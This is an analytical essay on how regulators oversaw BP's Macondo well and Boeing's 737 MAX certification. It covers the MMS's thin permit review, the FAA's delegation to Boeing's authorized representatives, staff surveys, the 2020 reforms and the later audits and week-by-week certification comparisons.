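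The office that reviewed permits was no better staffed. The chief counsel's team found that the New Orleans district handled 25 to 30 percent of Gulf permits and had one drilling engineer to review them. That engineer, Frank Patton, dealt with several hundred a year, or at least one every working day. MMS rules required companies to predict the underground pressures they would meet, but staff did not review the predictions for the deeper parts of a well. They could not recall the agency ever rejecting an application because a prediction looked doubtful.

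MMS staff also missed plainer problems. They said the only cementing requirement they routinely enforced was how far up the well the cement had to reach. BP's applications did not give the depth of the highest layer of oil or gas, so it would have been difficult to tell whether BP met the requirement. In three applications in the week before the blowout, BP also understated the volume of cement it would pump, giving 150 cubic feet (about 26 barrels) instead of the 60 barrels it planned to use. The smaller amount would have fallen far short of the requirement. The MMS approved all three applications, which suggests that nobody had checked whether the stated volume was enough. The error had no consequences because BP pumped the volume it had planned.

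On 16 April BP asked for permission to set a cement plug about 3,000 feet below the seabed, when the rules allowed no more than 1,000. It explained the request in 40 words, and the MMS approved it in less than 90 minutes. The official who approved it told the chief counsel's team that he had spoken to BP first. BP wanted the plug deeper to avoid damaging a sleeve that locks the casing to the wellhead, and the official admitted that he had no training in such sleeves. Under the plan, the crew would also replace heavy drilling mud with lighter seawater down to that depth before setting the plug. The mud's weight was helping to hold back the oil and gas, so until the plug was in place the well would depend on the cement at the bottom. Neither the official nor the rules addressed that risk.

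Inspections had similar gaps. Operators had to take the blowout preventer apart for a major inspection every three to five years. By April 2010, the main parts of the Deepwater Horizon's preventer had not been certified for nearly ten years. An MMS inspector visited the rig on 1 April and did not mention this, probably because the agency's checklist had no question about it. He had taken part in 73 earlier drilling inspections, but testified that he was "only in training" for them. A panel from the MMS's successor, the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, Regulation and Enforcement, found no evidence that poor maintenance had contributed to the preventer's failure (*Report Regarding the Causes of the April 20, 2010 Macondo Well Blowout*, 2011).

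The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their decisions. For Macondo, the MMS relied on studies covering large areas of the Gulf. In April 2007 it estimated that the most likely size of a large spill from a group of 11 planned lease sales was 4,600 barrels. The Macondo well released almost five million. In October 2007 the MMS concluded that the sale that included Macondo would have no new significant impact, which removed the need for a fuller study. On 6 April 2009 it approved BP's exploration plan under a "categorical exclusion", which exempted the plan from a thorough review of the site.

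BP's plan also lacked a blowout scenario, which estimates how much oil could escape and for how long, because the MMS had exempted most Gulf operators from providing one since 2003. Graham and Reilly thought the breakdown of environmental review was systemic. Each decision relied on an earlier, more general one, and no one at any stage studied what a large blowout at this site would do. A proper review would probably have done more to prepare people for the spill than to prevent it.

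### The blowout preventer and the drill pipe

A blowout preventer is a stack of valves that sits on top of the well at the seabed. Most of the valves close around the drill pipe. If they fail to contain the well, the crew can activate the blind shear ram, a pair of blades that should cut through the pipe and seal the well completely.

Between 2001 and 2004 the MMS received several reports warning that blowout preventers might not work. The first, in July 2001, recommended two blind shear rams on every preventer used in deep water. Another, in December 2002, gave a "grim picture" of the odds that a ram would secure a well in an emergency. A third, in March 2003, raised doubts about the backup systems meant to trigger the ram if the crew could not. A fourth, in September 2004, found that on some rigs then in operation, critical issues in ensuring that the rams could cut the pipe had not been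 considered.

When the MMS revised its drilling rules in February 2003, it required each operator to submit information with its permit application showing that the ram could cut the drill pipe at the highest surface pressure the operator expected. It did not require a second ram. The approach was sensible in principle, because pipes and preventers differ and the operator was in the best position to show that its own equipment would work. An MMS engineer could then judge whether the evidence was good enough.

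BP did not submit the information for Macondo, and Patton approved the permit without it. At a hearing in May 2010, which Courthouse News covered in *'It Was Kind of a Black Rain Coming Down on My Boat'*, Patton testified that he had been unaware of the requirement. "I've never looked for that statement there," he said, and he did not know whether his colleagues did. According to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, he also said that nobody had ever told him to look. The requirement had been the agency's response to a series of engineering warnings for seven years, but the only drilling engineer reviewing permits in the New Orleans district did not enforce it.

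Yet enforcing the requirement would probably have changed nothing. The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, Regulation and Enforcement reviewed evidence that, before BP applied for the permit, Transocean and Cameron, the preventer's manufacturer, had both determined that the ram could cut the pipe in use. If Patton had asked for proof, BP could presumably have sent it, and he would have had good grounds to approve the permit.

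When the well blew out, the forces buckled the drill pipe and pushed it to one side, partly beyond the reach of the ram's blades. The ram closed either that night or two days later, but it trapped part of the pipe and could not seal the well. To foresee this, someone would have had to ask whether the ram could cut an off-centre pipe, but the MMS asked operators about pressure instead.

The chief counsel's team believed that by the time the crew activated the blowout preventer, gas had already passed it and was expanding up the pipe to the rig. The explosions would therefore have happened, and the 11 men would have died, even if the preventer, including its ram, had worked perfectly. A working preventer might have stopped much of the 87-day leak.

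The National Academies concluded that both the industry and the government had wrongly trusted the blowout preventer as a fail-safe. The House Committee on Energy and Commerce found that operators do not usually test blind shear rams at the depths where they would have to work. Since the disaster, regulations have required an independent third party to verify what a ram can do, and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (2012) kept this requirement in its final rule. The requirement makes it more likely that someone competent will read the evidence, but the check would reveal a weakness like the one at Macondo only if the verifier also considered where the pipe might be inside the preventer.

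### Gifts and inspection forms

Two reports by the Interior Department's Inspector General damaged the MMS's reputation. The first, in September 2008, concerned a programme in Lakewood, Colorado, that took royalties in the form of oil and gas and then sold them. According to a summary by the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, the Inspector General found that between 2002 and 2006 about a third of the programme's staff had socialised with, and accepted gifts from, employees of companies with which they did official business. The investigation also found illegal drug use and sexual relationships with people in the industry. But the Lakewood staff did not approve wells or inspect rigs.

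The second report, dated 31 March 2010, is more relevant because it dealt with the district office in Lake Charles, Louisiana, which carried out inspections. The Inspector General found that before 2007 "a culture of accepting gifts from oil and gas companies was prevalent" there.

The gifts are well established, but the evidence for the report's best-known claim, about inspection forms, is much weaker. A confidential source told investigators that some inspectors had let company employees fill in the forms in pencil, then traced over the pencil in ink. The investigators found a small number of forms with both pencil and ink, but could not tell whether anyone had falsified them.

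A different office, in New Orleans, supervised the Macondo well. The chief counsel's team found no evidence that ethical lapses contributed to the blowout.

### What the companies did

All the main inquiries attributed the immediate causes to BP, Transocean and Halliburton, the contractor that cemented the well. The cement at the bottom of the well failed to keep out oil and gas. Some of Halliburton's own tests had shown that the mixture was unstable, and BP pumped less cement than usual because the rock around the well was fragile.

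On the afternoon and evening of 20 April the crew ran a negative pressure test, which lowers the pressure inside a well to see whether anything leaks in. Pressure in the drill pipe kept climbing back, to about 1,400 pounds per square inch, which meant the well was leaking. A Transocean employee attributed the reading to a "bladder effect", and BP's supervisors on the rig accepted the explanation. Everyone who later testified or spoke to the chief counsel's team about it agreed that no such effect exists. The crew went on replacing mud with seawater, missed further signs of trouble for most of an hour, and noticed the flow only minutes before the first explosion.

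Transocean had a similar incident in December 2009, when gas entered a well under one of its North Sea rigs after a successful negative pressure test. The company wrote up the lessons, but the investigators found no sign that anyone on the Deepwater Horizon had read them. The Macondo well was 38 days behind schedule and had cost more than $142 million, against a plan of $96 million. BP's staff denied that this had influenced them, but the investigators thought it reasonable to infer that it had, consciously or not, because so many of the decisions that added risk also saved time.

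The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, Regulation and Enforcement went furthest in clearing the regulator. Its panel concluded that neither Patton's approval of the permit, nor the MMS's exemptions, nor its inspections had caused the blowout. The bureau was the MMS under a new name, so it had an interest in that conclusion. But it also published its own staff's mistakes, and the chief counsel's team, which had no such interest, agreed with it on the important point that more inspectors on the rig would not have prevented the blowout.

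The Interior Department relied on this argument in July 2026, when it reunited offshore leasing and safety, which it had separated after the disaster. In Order 3451, *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, it wrote that reviews had traced the root causes primarily to operational failures by companies, "not organizational deficiencies within the former MMS". The order does not name the reviews.

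The National Commission blamed the companies for the accident and also found that their regulator, the MMS, was badly organised. Its co-chairs, Graham and Reilly, said that most of the mistakes at Macondo resulted from management failures by the three companies. They also told Congress that the MMS's responsibilities had created conflicts of interest, and asked for an independent safety agency to remedy them. The chief counsel's team called the MMS's regulatory structure inadequate for the risks of deepwater drilling. In 2026, the Interior Department kept revenue collection separate to avoid conflicts of interest.

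### Capture or lack of expertise

Some critics regard the MMS as a plain case of regulatory capture. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *BP and Other Companies Exploited a Regulatory Agency* (2017) blames the industry's long exploitation of a weak agency. According to the Ecological Society of America, Elizabeth Birnbaum, who directed the MMS until May 2010, had a more ordinary explanation: many regulators lived in the same communities as the people they regulated. She suggested rotating inspectors regularly.

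Macondo's permit record does not look much like regulatory capture. In March 2010 BP asked to postpone a scheduled test of the blowout preventer, and the MMS refused. The errors that officials overlooked in BP's applications did not benefit BP. The official who approved the deep plug lacked the training to assess it, which would have been a problem whatever his attitude to the oil industry.

MMS staff's narrow view of their job also mattered. They told the chief counsel's team that they had noticed risks in parts of BP's design but had not suggested changes, because their role was to check compliance with specific rules. One feared he might be held responsible if he recommended a design and it caused problems, a fear that more training would not have removed.

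The industry's influence is easier to see in how the government made its rules. The MMS proposed more regulation in 2000 and again in 2009, and companies objected both times. The agency gave way the first time, and it had not finished the second rulemaking when the well blew out. Companies also had access to officials above the agency. In 2001, for example, the API gave the Energy Department draft language for an executive order that made agencies report how their rules might reduce energy supply. Listening to objections is a normal part of making rules, and some of the industry's may have been right, but the MMS had few experts of its own who could judge which ones were.

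The Commission thought the agency's weakness had been a political choice. In a passage reproduced in *Here's the section from the National Commission report on the MMS failure* (2011), it wrote that responsibility was "best not assigned to MMS alone". The trade publication Oil & Gas IQ summarised the explanation that followed: the industry, members of Congress and several administrations had failed to support, or had openly resisted, tighter rules and the money to enforce them. If so, capture and incapacity both contributed. Lack of expertise explains better than capture why officials approved what BP sent them, but pressure from the industry and its political allies helps explain why they had so few experts and so few rules to apply.

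### How the case differs from Boeing's

Boeing's ARs knew the aircraft well, but they worked inside the company and had little duty to report what they knew. The MMS had nobody comparable at BP. Its officials were independent of BP but knew far less about the well than the company's engineers did.

BP also withheld less from its regulator than Boeing did. Boeing admitted that its pilots hid from the FAA that MCAS could operate at low speeds. BP left out some things, such as why it stopped drilling early, but it told the MMS how deep it wanted to set the plug and that it would run a negative pressure test. The official who read this had no rule to compare it with. MMS regulations did not require a negative pressure test, let alone specify how to interpret one. Nor did they require BP to report its tests of the cement or even to mention that it was using foamed cement, a less common type. Boeing's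 ARs had detailed federal regulations to apply, but even a fully independent reviewer at the MMS would have had little to enforce.

The FAA had years to examine the MAX before it carried passengers, and the flaw was in the design throughout. At Macondo, however, several of the worst decisions came in the last few days, and the crew misread the pressure test about two hours before the explosion. No review of BP's permit could have caught that mistake. The MMS could have required BP to define a failed test in advance and to consult its onshore engineers about any odd result, but someone on the rig would still have had to interpret the test.

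## Surveys and audits of the FAA's oversight of Boeing

Audits and surveys of everyday certification work help to show whether the failures over MCAS were typical. Several of them predate the crashes.

### Staffing

The Joint Authorities Technical Review counted 45 FAA staff for about 1,500 ARs, or one for every 33. Only 24 of the 45 were engineers (one for every 63 ARs), and only six of those were senior (one for every 250). In June 2020 the Transportation Department's inspector general counted 42 staff (one for every 36 ARs) and 23 engineers (one for every 65). The engineers did certification work as well as oversight, so the real ratios were worse.

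A ratio alone cannot show that the office was too small, because systems oversight is meant to need fewer people. But the FAA still had to work out how many people the office needed, and it had not. In *FAA Lacks an Effective Staffing Model and Risk-Based Oversight Process* (2015), the Department of Transportation OIG reported that the agency's staffing model assumed the same average oversight time for every company, whatever its size. The model did not include the Boeing office.

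In 2015 representatives of unions for FAA staff told the Government Accountability Office that the FAA had too few engineers and inspectors to oversee its existing designees. In 2017 PASS, NATCA and AFSCME argued in their *Aircraft Certification “Transformation” Pre-Decisional Involvement Report* that the agency had enough staff to oversee the high-risk parts of certification. They said that staffing had grown while the workload had been stable for a decade. The two positions are compatible if the problem was how the FAA used its engineers. According to the unions, the Boeing office concentrated on meeting Boeing's certification needs and devoted few resources to oversight.

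### The inspector general's audits

The inspector general's office had issued two warnings before the 2015 audit. In June 2011 it told the FAA to monitor ODA staff better and to train its own engineers. That November, in a list of the department's main challenges for fiscal year 2012, it added that some FAA offices had not effectively tracked or dealt with ODA staff who performed poorly.

For the 2015 audit, the OIG picked five manufacturers at random from the 46 with ODA approval and added a sixth to cover engines. The six included Boeing. The FAA supervised each company through an 18-item checklist every year and a team audit every two years. At five of the companies, the team audits of fiscal years 2013 and 2014 had produced 123 findings, roughly half of them minor, such as paperwork errors. One company had put its marketing name on a technical document instead of its official name. Another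 had left informal notes in a project folder, and the company and the FAA took more than a year to settle the matter.

FAA staff also reviewed few of the people doing delegated work. One inspector was responsible for nearly 400 company employees and reviewed nine of them in fiscal year 2014, or about 2 percent. The OIG's statistician calculated that a sample accurate to within 10 percentage points at 90 percent confidence would have needed almost 60 employees. The six companies had 411 delegated staff at suppliers' sites, 101 of them abroad. The FAA reviewed 16 of the 411, or 4 percent, all of them in the United States and from the same company. Of the 159 FAA inspectors and engineers on the six oversight teams, 70 had not completed the minimum number of inspections.

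If half of the findings were trivial, the companies may have been doing the important work well, but the FAA was in a poor position to know. Only one of the six offices used data to decide where to focus its oversight, and it had only just begun. The audit is therefore good evidence that the FAA could easily have missed a serious problem, but it is not evidence that one existed. Its tables do not name the companies, so they cannot show whether the FAA supervised Boeing better or worse than the rest.

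### The 2015 settlement

The FAA's enforcement cases are harder to dismiss as procedural because they concern specific alleged violations. By 2015 the agency was pursuing 13 such cases against Boeing, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. Most involved known problems that Boeing had failed to correct or had been slow to report. The problems included tools left inside aircraft and certification records that subcontractors had falsified.

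The FAA settled all 13 cases in December 2015. Boeing paid $12 million and risked another $24 million in penalties over the next five years. The initial payment was about 0.015 percent of Boeing's gross profits from 2010 to 2015, which totaled more than $80 billion.

One term of the settlement barred the holders of the top two positions in Boeing's ODA programme from advocating for the company. The House committee says the investigations behind the settlement had found ODA staff representing Boeing's interests when they should have represented the FAA's. If so, the FAA knew about this conflict of interest more than a year before it approved the MAX. In June 2019 the Washington Post reported that Boeing had not met some of its obligations under the settlement, and that the FAA had not sought the further penalties.

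### Boeing's survey of its ARs

In November 2016, four months before the FAA approved the MAX, Boeing surveyed its ODA staff, and more than 520 responded. Among the ARs who responded, 39 percent perceived potential undue pressure, and four-fifths of those had perceived it more than once. Another concern, shared by 29 percent, was the consequences of reporting it. In their comments, respondents mentioned heavy workloads, schedules and confusion from serving both as an AR and as one of Boeing's own technical experts.

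Other answers were more favourable. Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, told Congress that 97 percent of respondents understood how to report undue pressure. The Wall Street Journal reported that more than 80 percent were confident that procedures existed to deal with it.

The House committee writes in some places that the 39 percent had "experienced" undue pressure and in others that they had perceived "potential" pressure, a weaker claim. Bloomberg's *Congress Eyes Internal Employee Survey in Boeing Max Probe* (2019) also uses the weaker wording. The survey covered staff working on a range of airliners, so it does not measure pressure on the MAX programme specifically.

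The committee does not say how many people Boeing invited. If Boeing invited all of the roughly 1,500 ARs, about a third replied, and about 200 of them (39 percent of 520) reported pressure. The true share would be about 14 percent if none of the ARs who didn't reply had felt pressure, and about 79 percent if all of them had. The survey doesn't show where in that range the true share lies, because people with a grievance may be more likely to answer and people who fear their managers may be less likely to. But even the lowest figure means that about 200 people whose job was to judge on the FAA's behalf thought their employer might be pressuring them.

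### The FAA's survey of its own staff

Between October 2019 and February 2020, the MITRE Corporation, a non-profit research organisation, surveyed the FAA's Aviation Safety organisation, which includes the staff who certify aircraft. It received answers from 1,814 of 7,147 employees (25 percent). It also interviewed 17 executives and union leaders and held 25 focus groups in six cities.

About 71 percent of respondents believed their front-line manager supported safety, and 69 percent were comfortable reporting safety concerns. According to FlightGlobal, the draft report found a "good foundation for a strong safety culture".

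The employees had much less confidence in the agency's independence. Forty-nine percent disagreed that the FAA based safety decisions on data regardless of external pressure, and 43 percent thought it did not delegate certification work appropriately. Among staff of the Aircraft Certification Service, who deal with delegation most closely, 54 percent thought the FAA delegated inappropriately, and 56 percent thought outside pressure got in the way of safety decisions. One employee compared meetings with Boeing to "showing up to a knife fight with Nerf weapons" (toy guns that fire foam darts).

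Another 49 percent did not report their safety concerns because they believed nobody would deal with them. This seems to conflict with the 69 percent who were comfortable reporting, but some people may have felt free to speak up and thought it pointless.

The timing probably affected the answers. Both crashes had happened, Congress was investigating, and newspapers were blaming delegation, so some employees may have been repeating what they had read. There is no earlier survey for comparison, so nobody can tell how many would have given the same answers in 2016. The National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (2022) cautions more generally that surveys alone cannot reliably assess the beliefs that an organisation's members take for granted. It considers surveys combined with focus groups, the method MITRE used, an appropriate first step. The FAA has since developed a new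 questionnaire for the yearly assessments that Congress requires until 2031. *The Development and Implementation of a Safety Culture Survey* (Worthington, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes it. Repeating the questionnaire will make it possible to track changes.

### How much perceived pressure proves

Neither survey has a proper comparison group. No one put Boeing's questions to ARs at other manufacturers, so 39 percent might be unusually high or normal for company employees in this role. The closest comparison is in the OIG's 2015 audit, which mentions four company self-audits that recorded employees' concerns about undue pressure. The problem may therefore not have been confined to Boeing, but the audit does not identify the companies or say how many employees were concerned. Aviation Week's *Survey Highlights Issues Within Boeing’s Delegated Workforce* reports that 24.1 percent of ODA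 staff expressed some concern in a later survey commissioned by Boeing, but this figure offers a comparison only if the questions matched the earlier ones.

Many FAA staff also thought industry pressure affected decisions, even though Boeing does not employ them. The survey questions differed, so the percentages cannot show which group was under more pressure. If Boeing dislikes an FAA engineer's decision, it can appeal to the engineer's managers or to Congress.

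Perceived pressure also does not prove that any AR made a wrong finding, because an AR can feel pressure and resist it. Conversely, an AR who has come to share the company's priorities may feel no pressure, and their survey answer would count as favourable.

Enforcement records offer some check on these perceptions. They contain the regulator's allegations, but those allegations concern specific conduct and do not depend on who chose to answer a questionnaire. In November 2018 the FAA opened a formal compliance action, unrelated to the Lion Air crash, against Boeing over undue pressure on ODA staff. Two further investigations followed, and in August 2020 the agency proposed a $1.25 million fine, Shepardson reported for Reuters.

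### The safety record

Defenders of the American system could point to its safety record. From 2010 to 2018 US airlines had a single passenger death. In May 2019 Dan Elwell, then acting head of the FAA, told foreign aviation authorities that there had been one fatality in ten years, over 90 million flights. At the worldwide average of one fatal accident per 2.5 to 3 million flights, 90 million flights would have produced 30 to 36 fatal accidents. Luck cannot explain a gap that large, and the American system as a whole was doing a great deal right.

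The safety record is much weaker evidence of how well the FAA supervised Boeing. It covers only US airlines, and the two MAX crashes involved Indonesian and Ethiopian airlines. Elwell could therefore cite it accurately two months after the second crash, even though 346 people had died in crashes of an aircraft the FAA had approved.

The record also mostly reflects older designs. The 787 and the MAX, both of which the FAA later grounded, entered service only in 2011 and 2017, so for most of the decade passengers flew mainly on aircraft certified under earlier arrangements. Those arrangements also relied on designees, so the record is some evidence for delegation in general, but not for the ODA system.

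A new design can also fly for a long time before its accident record shows whether it is safe. Suppose a new type has made 100,000 flights without a fatal accident. A standard statistical rule gives the upper limit on its fatal accident rate, at 95 percent confidence, as three divided by the number of flights. That is about one in 33,000 flights, at least 75 times the worldwide average. Certification is meant to find dangers that could easily cause no accident in that many flights.

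A good safety record can coexist with weak oversight because most designs are sound to begin with. Manufacturers have strong reasons to avoid crashes, and pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers prevent many faults from becoming accidents. A reviewer who would miss a fatal flaw does no visible harm until a design contains one. The House committee thought the good record had made both Boeing and the FAA complacent. The National Academies describe the same danger in general terms, citing the psychologist James Reason on organisations that "forget to be afraid".

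### Why the warnings changed little

By March 2017 the FAA had received the inspector general's audits, settled the enforcement cases and read a formal dissent from its employees' unions, but it continued to expand delegation.

Congress and the industry were both pushing the FAA towards greater delegation. A 2012 law told the agency to work with the industry on reforming certification. The resulting committee, chaired jointly by an FAA manager and a Boeing official who worked on the company's ODA, recommended expanding the programme. The inspector general's 2015 audit recommended better-targeted oversight rather than less delegation, and industry representatives agreed that inspectors spent too much time on paperwork. The FAA could therefore treat the criticism as a reason to complete its move to systems oversight.

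In a dissent dated 6 February 2017, the unions PASS, NATCA and AFSCME opposed a plan to cut the share of certification resources spent on direct involvement in projects from about 40 percent to 15 percent. They asked why the FAA wanted to change a system that had produced "the safest time in aviation history". They listed seven cases as examples of FAA staff catching design errors before aircraft entered service, including fuel vents in a lightning zone on an Embraer aircraft. They also warned that audits after certification would probably miss unsafe features. The unions had an interest in keeping their members' work. The FAA's managers replied that they too wanted to concentrate on the greatest risks, and the agency went ahead with the reorganisation in July 2017.

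In June 2015 the FAA adopted a policy that favoured counselling and training over fines. Its aircraft certification office took 90 percent fewer enforcement actions in 2019 than in 2012. The Government Accountability Office found that the FAA had not evaluated whether the policy improved safety.

Leverkuhn and Teal, the two men in charge of the MAX programme, knew about Boeing's survey but did not regard undue pressure as a significant problem. The survey had little chance to influence anyone outside the company. Congress obtained it from an individual in 2019, and Bloomberg notes that it was not among the documents Boeing formally handed over.

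These warnings are easier to pick out now than they were then. The Department of Transportation's inspector general and the Government Accountability Office audit the FAA frequently, and the audits of 2011 to 2015 described weak procedures, not a dangerous aircraft. No FAA manager could have learned from them to look at MCAS. But they did identify the weakness that let MCAS through, which was that the FAA had no reliable way of directing its few engineers to whatever was new and risky. The agency accepted the recommendation to develop tools for this and promised them by 31 March 2017, which turned out to be about three weeks after it approved the MAX. In 2021 the inspector general reported that the FAA had still not put a risk-based approach in place.

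## What happened when the two arrangements were changed

The US government changed both systems after the disasters. The Interior Department began to break up the MMS in May 2010, the month after the blowout, and Congress rewrote parts of the ODA programme in December 2020, 21 months after the second MAX crash. In July 2026, a week apart, the Interior Department put offshore leasing and safety back together and the FAA let Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for all new MAX and 787 aircraft again. The years in between provide less evidence than one might hope about whether closer supervision helped.

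### What the 2020 Act changed

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020 kept delegation, and many of its changes concern the position of ARs, whom it calls unit members. Under the 2005 rule, the company chose them. The U.S. Code now requires the FAA to approve each person an aircraft designer selects for its ODA unit from January 2022 onwards. It also lets the FAA allow a new member to work conditionally for up to 30 days, but only if the company has a safety management system and has satisfied the FAA that such members' decisions are reliable.

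Under Boeing's old procedures, ARs took problems to the company's own unit first. The U.S. Code now prohibits both the company and the head of the FAA from preventing communication between ARs and FAA staff. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*, the Act also made it unlawful to interfere with ARs' duties, including by putting undue pressure on them or giving them work unrelated to certification. However, a right to call the FAA is weaker than a duty to do so. The ARs who knew about the ten-second simulator test had no obligation to report it, and permission alone might not have changed what they did.

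The Act instead requires the company applying for certification to give the FAA safety-critical information about its design. This includes how any system that can act on the controls without a command from the crew, as MCAS could, works and how it might fail. The Act also limits what the FAA can delegate. If the failure of a design feature could be hazardous or catastrophic, the agency must check the company's assumptions about how pilots will behave before it delegates the finding, unless the task is routine. Under this rule, the FAA would have had to check Boeing's four-second assumption on the MAX, although the figure came from the FAA's own guidance.

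Not long before the 2020 Act, Congress had been expanding delegation. According to the notes in the U.S. Code, the Act struck out a clause that required the FAA to "delegate fully" to a company the functions listed in its procedures manual, with some exceptions. That clause had become law on 5 October 2018, 24 days before the Lion Air crash.

The U.S. Congress also authorised $27 million for each of the fiscal years 2021 to 2023 for the FAA to recruit and keep engineers, inspectors and specialists in human factors (how people interact with machines). But most of the Act deals with delegated work, and the FAA never delegated the decision on pilot training. The duty to disclose is the provision described here that would most clearly have affected that decision.

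### Whether ARs became freer from pressure

The Act required the FAA to convene an expert panel on the ODA programme within 30 days. The FAA took more than two years, convening it on 1 March 2023. The law reserved the panel's 24 seats for NASA, FAA staff, unions, airlines, other companies with ODAs and independent experts, among others. A finding needed the support of 10 members and a recommendation the support of 18, so any seven members could block a recommendation.

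The FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*, completed in February 2024, draws on more than 250 interviews, seven surveys and over 4,000 pages of Boeing documents. The panel concluded that Boeing's reorganisation of its ODA unit had reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation. But the company could still punish an AR through pay or through the ranking it uses to choose whom to furlough. An AR's ordinary supervisor, who influenced the AR's salary and career, also took part in the yearly audit of the AR's work for the FAA. Some ARs told the panel that their managers had begun to treat them differently or had changed their assignments when they hadn't asked for a change.

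Part of the reorganisation had not been put into practice. Some engineers had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still answered to the old ones, and the written procedures the panel reviewed still described the old structure. When the panel asked for figures showing whether the changes had worked, Boeing supplied none. The panel inferred that the company was not monitoring their effects.

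The FAA could also undermine ARs. FAA employees described cases in which the agency's managers made agreements with Boeing that overruled both the ARs and the FAA team overseeing them, without consulting either. An AR who takes an unpopular position on the government's behalf has little reason to do so again if the government then sides with the employer. The Act protects ARs from interference by the company, but that protection does little when FAA managers themselves give in to the company.

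The panel also heard that FAA staff had good working relationships with ARs and sometimes asked them about matters outside their delegated duties, such as problems with suppliers or with aircraft already in service. It recommended that the FAA stop pressing ARs for such information. This protects ARs, whom their company may otherwise regard as informers. However, much of what the FAA failed to learn about MCAS also lay outside the ARs' formal duties. If the FAA stops asking, it will depend more on the company's own disclosures.

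These findings are the best evidence on whether the Act and Boeing's reorganisation protected ARs, and they are mildly encouraging. But the FAA's expert panel worked mainly from interviews and documents, and had no equivalent study from before the changes. Its view that there were fewer opportunities for retaliation is a judgement about the unit's structure, and does not show how often managers pressured ARs before or after the changes, or whether any finding came out differently as a result. The FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of which were for Boeing alone, in its *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024).

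### The missing bolts

On 5 January 2024, while the panel was still working, a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 about six minutes after take-off from Portland, Oregon. A door plug is a section of fuselage that fills an exit opening the airline does not use. A flight attendant and seven passengers had minor injuries.

According to the NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025), the door plug was missing all four of the bolts that stop it from sliding upwards. It had moved up by fractions of an inch on earlier flights until it came free. Boeing workers had opened it at the factory in Renton, Washington, to repair some nearby rivets. Company procedure required them to create a removal record, which would have led to an inspection once the plug was back in place, but nobody created one, so the work wasn't inspected.

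The NTSB attributed the accident to Boeing's inadequate training, guidance and oversight of its factory workers. It also named the FAA's ineffective surveillance and audit planning as a contributing cause. Workers had been failing to follow the removal procedure for at least ten years, and the FAA had accepted corrections from Boeing that did not solve the problem.

The FAA had already taken back the final check on new MAXs from Boeing's ARs. Since November 2019, only the FAA could issue their airworthiness certificates, and it had promised to review each aircraft in person. Boeing delivered the Alaska Airlines aircraft in October 2023, so the FAA must have issued its certificate, but the aircraft still left the factory without the bolts.

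An inspector at the end of the production line would have struggled to find the fault, because the cabin lining probably hid the plug by then and there was no removal record to raise suspicion. Boeing's ARs would presumably have missed it too. It would have been easier to catch earlier, when somebody could have watched the repair or noticed how often workers skipped the paperwork.

DOT OIG's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) helps to explain why the FAA did neither. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the agency had carried out more than 300 audits of Boeing and its suppliers in three years, when its policy required 54. Inspectors largely chose which processes to examine and tended to pick ones they already knew. They rarely visited outside the Monday-to-Friday first shift, although some work happened only at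 other times. The audit database recorded a process only if the inspector had found a problem, so nobody could list which of the more than 6,800 final assembly processes for the 737 and 787 the FAA had never examined.

Inspectors also tended to treat each fault as a separate event. Of 107 violations concerning inspection and testing at the 737 factory, they classed three as systemic. They classed faulty work instructions as isolated, even though Boeing used the same instructions on every aircraft. If a fault was classed as isolated, Boeing did not have to look for its root cause. When Boeing did offer a root cause, the FAA could be undemanding. On at least three occasions it accepted an explanation that referred to "institutionalized inertia in the inherited legacy build process mindset".

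The FAA's effort is therefore a poor measure of what it achieved. The agency carried out almost six times the required number of audits, but these did not make up for the lack of targeting, which the inspector general had already criticised in 2015.

One finding in the audit suggests that a well-chosen check can be useful. When a factory first makes a part, it is supposed to inspect it against every design requirement and repeat the inspection until the part passes. Only one of the 787's seven fuselage sections had completed this inspection, and it was also the only section with no reported manufacturing errors. One supplier did its first such inspection on the 534th section it built. Seven sections are far too few to prove that the inspections prevented errors, and a well-run factory might be good at both inspecting and building. But the FAA did not require its staff to look at the inspection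 records, and did not know that most were missing or showed failures.

The DOT OIG also found that the FAA was slow to resolve allegations of undue pressure in Boeing's factories. FAA managers had begun a request to expand the duties of Boeing's ODA without knowing that investigations of such allegations were under way. The FAA had also set no criteria for deciding when to return the authority Boeing had lost.

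### Boeing and the FAA take turns

From 29 September 2025, Boeing's ARs issued airworthiness certificates for some new MAX and 787 aircraft one week, and FAA inspectors issued them the next. This was the most direct comparison of company and government inspectors that either case offers. The FAA said at the time that the arrangement would free its inspectors to watch critical stages of assembly. In July 2026 it reported "comparable production quality findings" over eight months, whichever side issued the certificates, and it restored Boeing's full authority from 20 July.

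Comparing inspectors who take turns has advantages over comparing one year with another. The FAA's inspectors and Boeing's ARs examined aircraft from the same factories in the same months, built by much the same workforce. If the ARs had overlooked common faults that the FAA's inspectors noticed, the difference should have appeared from week to week.

However, Boeing knew which weeks were its own. The inspector general had noted that the company could change its production schedule without notice, which in principle would let it move a problem aircraft to a week that suited it. Boeing also had a lot to gain from a good result. Once a comparison ends, ARs may become less careful and their managers less patient with them.

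Similar findings also do not show that either Boeing or the FAA found every defect, because both could have missed the same ones. To check for this, the FAA would need an independent measure, such as a second team re-inspecting a sample of the aircraft, or a count of the defects that airlines find after delivery. The FAA's announcement did not include the number of aircraft or findings, or how large a difference would have counted against Boeing.

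A rough calculation shows how hard it would be to detect a difference in how well the two teams catch the most serious faults. Suppose Boeing built 42 MAXs a month, the limit the FAA set in 2025. Over eight months it would build 336 aircraft, or 168 for each team if the comparison covered them all. Suppose also that one aircraft in a thousand has a fault as serious as the missing bolts, and that FAA inspectors catch every such fault while Boeing's ARs catch none. The chance that the FAA's 168 aircraft include at least one with such a fault is 1 − 0.999¹⁶⁸, or about 15 percent. In the other 85 percent of cases, neither team would find such a fault, so their records on these faults would look the same.

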